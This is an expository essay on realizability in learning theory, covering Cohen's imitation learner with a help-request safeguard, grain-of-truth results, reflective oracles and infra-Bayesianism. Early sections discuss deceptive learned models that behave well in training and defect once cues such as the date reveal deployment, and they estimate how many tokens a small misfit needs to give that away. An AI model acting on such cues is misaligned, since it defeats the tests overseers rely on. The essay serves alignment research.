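Some proposals for safe AI use disagreement among a learner's hypotheses as a safeguard, and they need realizability to work. In 2021 Michael Cohen described one in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers. It addresses the danger that a learned model has its own goals and behaves well until a critical moment. Cohen's learner imitates a human demonstrator. It tracks many hypotheses about the demonstrator and deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. With the remaining probability, it asks the human what to do.

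For instance, suppose two plausible hypotheses give a pair of actions the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner never takes an action more often than the human would. An event that would be very unlikely if the human were acting then stays unlikely when the learner acts, and the requests for help become rare over time.

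The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator has positive prior weight. Cohen argues that the usual objection about embedded agents doesn't apply, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates. But if every plausible hypothesis assigns 5% probability to a dangerous action that the human would never take, the lowest probability is 5% and the learner doesn't ask the human. This is what Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call an invisible error, and the safeguard can't detect it.

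In the comments, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a problem that arises even if the assumption holds. He described a case in which the number of requests grows in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the correct hypothesis, which he put below 2^(−100 trillion). Cohen called the case unrealistic because most wrong hypotheses would fail as soon as the learner saw a paragraph of real text. Vanessa Kosoy then sketched an algorithm for a simplified setting. The number of requests it makes depends mainly on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' total prior weight to that of the true hypothesis. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2^100 or more. He also expected that a practical version would have to give up realizability.

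A second exchange, between Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, concerned whether good behaviour in training is evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Hubinger co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term "inner alignment". Kosoy proposed training a predictor entirely in artificial environments drawn from a broad prior. It would earn rewards for accurate predictions and penalties for claiming too much, and it could decline to answer. She argued that if the predictor made almost no mistakes in those environments, then under realizability it would be very unlikely to make them in the real world.

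Hubinger replied that realizability hardly helps, because having a correct model in the class offers no protection if training finds a deceptive one first. A deceptive model could also behave well until it learned that it was no longer in training, for example from the date or from news that someone had factored a famous large number. Kosoy answered that a model trained only in artificial worlds has no such clues, because under realizability the real world is another draw from the same prior.

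Hubinger and Kosoy turned out to be using "realizability" differently. Hubinger meant only that the true model has some prior weight. Kosoy meant that one can reason as if the real environment had been sampled from the prior. Hubinger agreed that under her definition the difficulty lies in the assumption, but he doubted that it would hold in practice.

Kosoy's argument holds on average over the prior, but the predictor has to work in the one world people live in. If it fails in one artificial world in a million, the real world could be among the failures unless its prior weight is greater than one in a million. If the real world's weight is 2^(−100), ruling this out would require a failure rate below 2^(−100), which no feasible amount of testing could establish.

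Near-realizability weakens the argument further, because a model can use a small misfit to tell deployment from training. If the real world differed from the closest artificial one by only 0.01 nats per token, a judge who knew both distributions would need about 460 tokens to tell them apart at odds of 100 to one. A trained network would probably need far more, because it is a much worse judge and has not been trained on the real distribution, but a system in use for a year might read billions of tokens. Even an ideal judge would remain unsure after a billion tokens only if the difference were around a billionth of a nat per token.

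## Can a learner model agents as complex as itself?

Michael Cohen could defend the realizability assumption for his imitator partly because an imitator can be bigger than the person it copies. A learner can't be bigger than the agents it models if they are learners of its own size. Demski and Garrabrant summarize the difficulty as "An agent can't fit inside its own head", which covers several obstacles with different remedies. The learner may lack the memory to store a model of another agent, or the time to run it. Even with enough memory and time, it may face an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the prediction.

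### Storing the other agent

Suppose a world consists of an agent with B bits of memory and an environment with W bits. The world has 2^(B+W) possible states and the agent has only 2^B, so the agent can't have a different internal state for every state of the world. If W is just 10, each state of the agent's memory must correspond to an average of 1,024 world states.

This count rules out a perfect record of an arbitrary world, but a world with patterns can have a description much shorter than a full record of its state. Self-description in particular takes less space than the slogan suggests, because a program can contain its own complete source code. Such a program, called a quine, stores a passage of text that spells out its instructions. The instructions use the passage twice, once to reproduce themselves and once to reproduce the passage as a quotation. A quine is only about twice as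 long as its instructions alone. Demski and Garrabrant use the same trick to write an agent and a universe that refer to each other's code.

A quine contains a description of its own fixed code, but not of the changing contents of its memory. An infinite object such as a fractal can contain an exact copy of itself, but a finite memory has no room for a full copy of its current contents alongside anything else. A learner usually doesn't need that copy because it can read its memory directly.

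The storage a learner needs to model other agents depends on how much they have in common with it. A network with 8 billion 16-bit weights fills 16 gigabytes. A separately trained network of the same size makes different predictions, as the spread between training runs shows, and describing it exactly could take another 16 gigabytes. An exact copy needs almost no extra storage, because the learner already has the weights and only has to store the text the copy has read. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 220 kilobytes, so the contexts of about 73,000 copies would fit in the space of one set of weights.

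### Running it

A network can predict what an exact copy will do by running itself on the copy's input. The 8-billion-weight network does about 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. Generating a copy's 1,000-token reply before writing its own reply of the same length doubles the arithmetic. This is feasible for a system that can write out intermediate steps, but not for a network that has to answer in a single pass.

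If the copy is also trying to predict the network, each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a paper on the foundations of game theory, gives this as a reason why programs can't in general predict each other by simulation. With three players, each simulation also contains two more, so the number of runs roughly doubles with each level and reaches 2,047 at ten levels.

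The players could agree to stop at some depth, but then their models are slightly wrong. A player who looks ten levels deep models an opponent who looks nine levels deep, when the real opponent looks ten. This error probably matters little in many games, but in matching pennies it makes the approach fail. In that game, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose a player at depth 0 plays heads, and a player at any greater depth predicts the choice of an opponent one level shallower and plays the winning reply.

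| Depth of both players | Matcher plays | Opponent plays | Who predicted wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Matcher |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | Opponent |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Matcher |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | Opponent |

The moves repeat every four levels, so one player is wrong at every depth, and more computing power only changes which one.

### Agents that react to the forecast

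Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. Any map that commits to one route will be wrong, however much the mapmaker knows about roads.

The same problem can be stated in terms of log loss. A forecaster announces a probability of heads, and then a contrarian plays heads if that probability is 50% or less and tails if it is more. The forecaster has always given the side that comes up a probability of at most 50%, so it loses at least ln 2 (0.693 nats) every round. Anyone who hears the announcement can predict the contrarian perfectly, so none of this loss is entropy. The contrarian follows a one-line rule, so this obstacle does not depend on the relative size of the two agents.

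A contrarian who reacts more gradually is easier to forecast. Suppose it plays heads with probability 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the announced probability of heads. If the forecaster announces 60%, the contrarian plays heads 60% of the time, so the forecast is right. At least one self-fulfilling forecast exists whenever the response changes continuously with the announcement. The abrupt contrarian has none because its response jumps at 50%, but it would have one if it flipped a fair coin whenever the forecast was exactly 50%.

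Game theory uses randomness in a similar way. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each side half the time. A forecast of 50% is then correct, and neither player can profit from knowing it. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, this solution assumes the players already know each other's strategies, and doesn't explain how players who start out uncertain could learn them.

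### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions for such learning in 1993. Players in an infinitely repeated game start with beliefs about one another's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and always choose what looks best given those beliefs. If every player's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, then play settles close to a Nash equilibrium. For any ε > 0, there eventually comes a point after which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

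The condition is hard to meet. Each player has a prior over some class of strategies and plays a best response to that prior. The other players do the same, so the class must also contain the best responses to beliefs about the class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a small class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The class contains strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who believes the other uses one of these will cooperate until a defection seems imminent and then defect for good. That plan is in the class, so both players have a grain of truth. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies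 the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in it.

Larger classes have the same difficulty. A player who considers every computable strategy needs an uncomputable one to respond optimally, just as AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents that are part of each other's environment can't both meet that requirement.

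John Nachbar proved that for many games no class can do everything one might want. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarize his conditions, which can't all hold at once:

- Each player learns to predict the others' moves.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
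- For every strategy that randomizes, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomizing one would make with at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal response in the class.

In matching pennies, two deterministic players can't both predict each other correctly and respond optimally, because both would then win the next round and only one can. They can both do so only if they randomize.

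### Oracles that randomize

Reflective oracles make it possible for a learner to model agents as complex as itself. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about its own effects.

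Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries an oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. But if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, and the answer should have been yes. The only consistent policy is to answer yes half the time. The program's probability is then exactly one half, and a reflective oracle may give any answer when the true probability equals the threshold in the query. The program is the abrupt contrarian with a coin flip added at the point where its response jumps.

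The same device gives players a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show that the class of all strategies that programs with access to the oracle can follow contains both the Bayesian mixture over the class and the best response to that mixture. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, a player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes the first action. If the actions are worth the same, the oracle may randomize its answer, which randomizes the player's choice.

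The class avoids Nachbar's result because it does not satisfy the condition about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy that works through a numbered list of all programs. In round t it queries the oracle for program t's move and plays the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore makes at least one move that this strategy would never make.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised another objection. A rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if both sides look exactly equally good. If someone adds a small random amount to the payoffs, exact equality has probability zero, so the players stop randomizing and fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't cover arbitrary perturbations, because its class is countable, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly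 equal. This is a valid defence of the theorem, but the result then depends heavily on the oracle, because two ordinary networks would have nothing to balance their beliefs so precisely.

The oracle is also out of reach in practice. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of approximations that converge to the right answers. But the program can't determine how close each approximation is, and no program can compute a reflective oracle outright. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with reflective oracles have unlimited processing power and therefore know every consequence of their beliefs. The construction overcomes the reaction obstacle but leaves the time obstacle in place, because it assumes unlimited computation.

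### What a grain of truth doesn't guarantee

Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the players know which game they are playing. Without that assumption, Bayesian players can fail to reach an equilibrium even though each player's prior contains a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the opponent always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior gives a high probability to getting nothing forever after any change of behaviour, so neither tries one, and neither gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

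Agents that explore more do better. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that agents who do this over the oracle class approach an equilibrium even in an unknown game. But these agents don't learn to predict what would happen in situations that never arise. The models that gave good directions through Manhattan were similarly limited, and did worse when forced to take a detour.

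Wyeth and colleagues prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper, which two of them (Leike and Taylor) co-wrote, didn't fully state or prove one. In their result for matching pennies, Bayesian players, who have no built-in reason to randomize, end up choosing each side about half the time if they care mainly about the current round.

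It also applies the oracle class to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future moves, as it predicts everything else, instead of planning them. The agent picks the current action that looks best given those predictions. An earlier analysis suggested that Self-AIXI would come to act like AIXI. That analysis assumed that the agent's hypotheses included its own strategy, which is true of the oracle class, but it didn't construct such a class itself.

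*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends self-prediction into a theory of agents that are uncertain about themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can treat its own behaviour as evidence about others that run a similar algorithm, so it can cooperate in ways that agents with a sharp boundary between self and world can't. The paper proves that ideal versions of these agents can form consistent predictions of one another to unlimited depth. The ideal agents start from a prior over all programs, so the result is a standard to aim at rather than a method for networks of limited size.

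### A world bigger than any agent

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed instead assume, in their big world hypothesis, that the learner is far smaller than its world, and ask how it should behave. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls the assumption obvious "because the world contains many other agents". He concludes that every agent's approximations will be severe, so an agent has to keep learning and fit its approximation to the part of the world it is currently in. He and Javed have founded a company to build such agents, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

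Continual learning can make up for a lack of capacity. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time for 1,000 flips, then 20% for the next 1,000, and so on. A learner that has to settle on one probability does best by predicting 50%, which gives an expected loss 0.193 nats per flip above the entropy. A learner that keeps predicting roughly the share of heads in the last 50 flips reduces this excess loss by about nine tenths, to about 0.02 nats per flip, even though it has no model of when the coin changes and uses only one probability at a time.

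Alex Lewandowski and colleagues formalized the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Earlier work limited the agent directly, for example by capping its memory, which also prevents it from benefiting from scale. Lewandowski and colleagues instead let the agent be any finite size but place it inside a world that can run any program. Conway's Game of Life is such a world. It is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite region of the grid that takes inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs. Its capacity can't exceed the size of that region, so the agent can't implement some sequences of inputs and outputs, however large the region is.

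This is a counting argument like the one about bits of memory, and it also doesn't show how far the agent falls short on anything that matters. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore add an objective called interactivity. It measures how complex the agent's future behaviour would look to someone who hadn't seen its past, minus how complex it would look to someone who had. An agent scores low if it repeats one action, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but learnable. They prove that the best possible score depends on capacity, and that an agent pursuing interactivity is suboptimal if it ever stops learning.

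The second of these results follows largely from the definition. In the version the researchers can compute, the score is the prediction error of a frozen predictor minus that of one that keeps learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. The theorem makes interactivity a good test of continual learning, but it doesn't prove that an agent with some other goal, such as winning at chess, would do worse if it stopped learning.

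In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to produce a stream of them that a simple linear predictor could predict if it kept learning, but not if it stopped. When the agent used a deep network of ReLU units, its score collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. An agent with a deep linear network, which has many layers but no activation functions between them, kept its score up by producing actions in a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to the linear network raised the score a lot, while widening the layers raised it only slightly.

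A deep linear network can represent only linear functions, so its hypothesis class is far smaller than that of a ReLU network of similar size. It still did better, which suggests that the ability to keep adapting depends on more than what a network can represent. But the experiment had no outside environment or other agents, so it isn't evidence about how well either network would model a world bigger than itself.

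### Why scaling doesn't settle the matter

The optimistic case for large networks assumes that the target doesn't change as the network grows. This is a reasonable assumption for a fixed body of text, but not for a world in which the other agents are growing too. Suppose a learner shares its world with nine other agents of its own size, and the rest of the world has a fixed size of 1,000 units.

| Size of each agent | Size of everything outside the learner | Learner's size as a share of that |
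| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,009 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,090 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 91,000 | 11% |

Growth helps a great deal at first, because the learner catches up with the fixed part of the world. After that, the ratio of its capacity to what it must model levels off near one ninth, because if every agent grows tenfold, each has ten times the capacity but also ten times as much to model.

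An economic model has the same feature. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies a decision-maker with limited memory as both memory and the complexity of the world increase. If memory grows faster than complexity, the loss from the best way of learning goes to zero. If memory per state of the world doesn't increase, then under an additional assumption the loss eventually rises above its earlier level, even though the decision-maker has more memory. This is a theory of an idealized decision-maker, not of neural networks, but it shows that a larger absolute capacity needn't make learning easier.

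The table covers the case where the nine other agents are all different. If they are copies of the learner, the learner has to store only one set of weights, and scaling helps again. Real cases are probably in between, since networks trained on similar text learn many of the same things. Shared knowledge reduces the storage problem, but the learner still has to run each agent to simulate it, and larger agents take more compute to run.

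### Predicting behaviour instead of the agent

A defender of large networks can reply that a learner only needs to predict what other agents do, which can be far simpler than their internal workings. If an agent with 8 billion weights chooses among four actions in each of 1,000 situations, its choices can be recorded in 2,000 bits, while its weights take up 128 billion. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point when they write that an agent in a world bigger than itself has to rely on high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs instead of atoms.

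This is the best answer to the storage obstacle, and people depend on it constantly. A passenger can predict that a bus driver will stop at a red light without knowing anything about the driver's brain. Skill can even make an agent easier to predict at the right level of detail. An amateur can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can be almost sure who will win.

Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that limits how far a bounded agent can fall short of the best unbounded agent. The bounded agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error, starting from optimistic estimates, and the limit depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. The theorem is encouraging because it shows that a small agent can learn something useful in a complex world, but the maximum shortfall is small only if the environment isn't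 too complex for the agent.

Complicated agents can have simple behaviour, but simple agents can also be hard to predict. A short program with a 256-bit secret key can produce a stream of bits that, as far as anyone knows, no practical predictor can distinguish from coin flips. A predictor without the key will lose about 0.693 nats per bit, even though the program is deterministic. An agent can therefore make itself unpredictable with little computation.

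An agent that doesn't know it is a target is easier to exploit. The program that beat the Go engine KataGo only had to find one kind of position that KataGo misjudged. A learner can therefore know enough about a stronger agent to exploit it without being able to predict most of what it does.

Whether behaviour is simple enough to predict also depends on the purpose of the prediction. A player who only wants to break even in matching pennies does not need a model of the opponent, because playing at random wins half the time against anyone. To cooperate with another agent over a long period, a learner may need to know what the agent would do in circumstances that have never come up, such as when it could cheat without being caught. The agent's past behaviour provides little evidence about such cases, so a learner without access to the agent's internals would have to extrapolate.

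### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a learning theory designed for incomplete models. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the set contains the real distribution. The learner picks the plan with the best expected result under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that plan.

Suppose a learner can bet on each bit in a sequence before seeing it, winning a dollar if it is right and losing a dollar if it is wrong. It may also pass. The even-numbered bits are always zero, but another agent, far more complex than the learner, chooses the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian learner would need a hypothesis about that agent, while an infra-Bayesian learner only needs the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero, which allows any behaviour by the other agent. The infra-Bayesian learner bets on zero in the even rounds,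 passes in the odd ones, and earns an average of 50 cents a round whatever the other agent does.

The approach also works against opponents who react. In matching pennies, a matcher who knows nothing about the opponent can guarantee winning half the rounds on average by choosing at random. If the matcher has a true hypothesis that the opponent plays heads with at least 60% probability in every round, always playing heads guarantees winning at least 60% on average. Neither guarantee requires predicting the next move, and both hold even if the opponent anticipates the matcher's strategy, provided the hypothesis is true.

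That last condition brings back a form of realizability, because the real distribution must lie inside one of the learner's hypotheses. It no longer has to be one of those hypotheses itself, and this much weaker requirement is the main attraction of the theory. The objection is that a hypothesis that is both true and useful may still need an infeasible amount of detail. "Every even-numbered bit is zero" is easy to state and check. To express "This agent will keep its promises" as a set of probability distributions, however, the learner has to specify which sequences of observations count as a broken promise, and that may take a detailed model of the agent and its circumstances.

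A learner can avoid the detail by using looser hypotheses, but these give weaker guarantees. Suppose an even-numbered bit is occasionally 1, so the strict hypothesis is false, and the learner instead assumes that each even-numbered bit is zero with a probability of at least 99%. With one-dollar stakes, it can still expect to gain at least 98 cents per even round. But if a wrong bet costs $1,000 and a correct one still wins $1, the worst-case expected loss is about $9 per bet, so the learner declines every bet. If the true rate of ones is one in 10,000, it forgoes an expected gain of about 90 cents each time. To accept the bet, it would need a true hypothesis that puts the rate below about one in 1,000. When the bits come from an agent as complex as the learner, the learner may be unable to establish this without modelling much of the agent.
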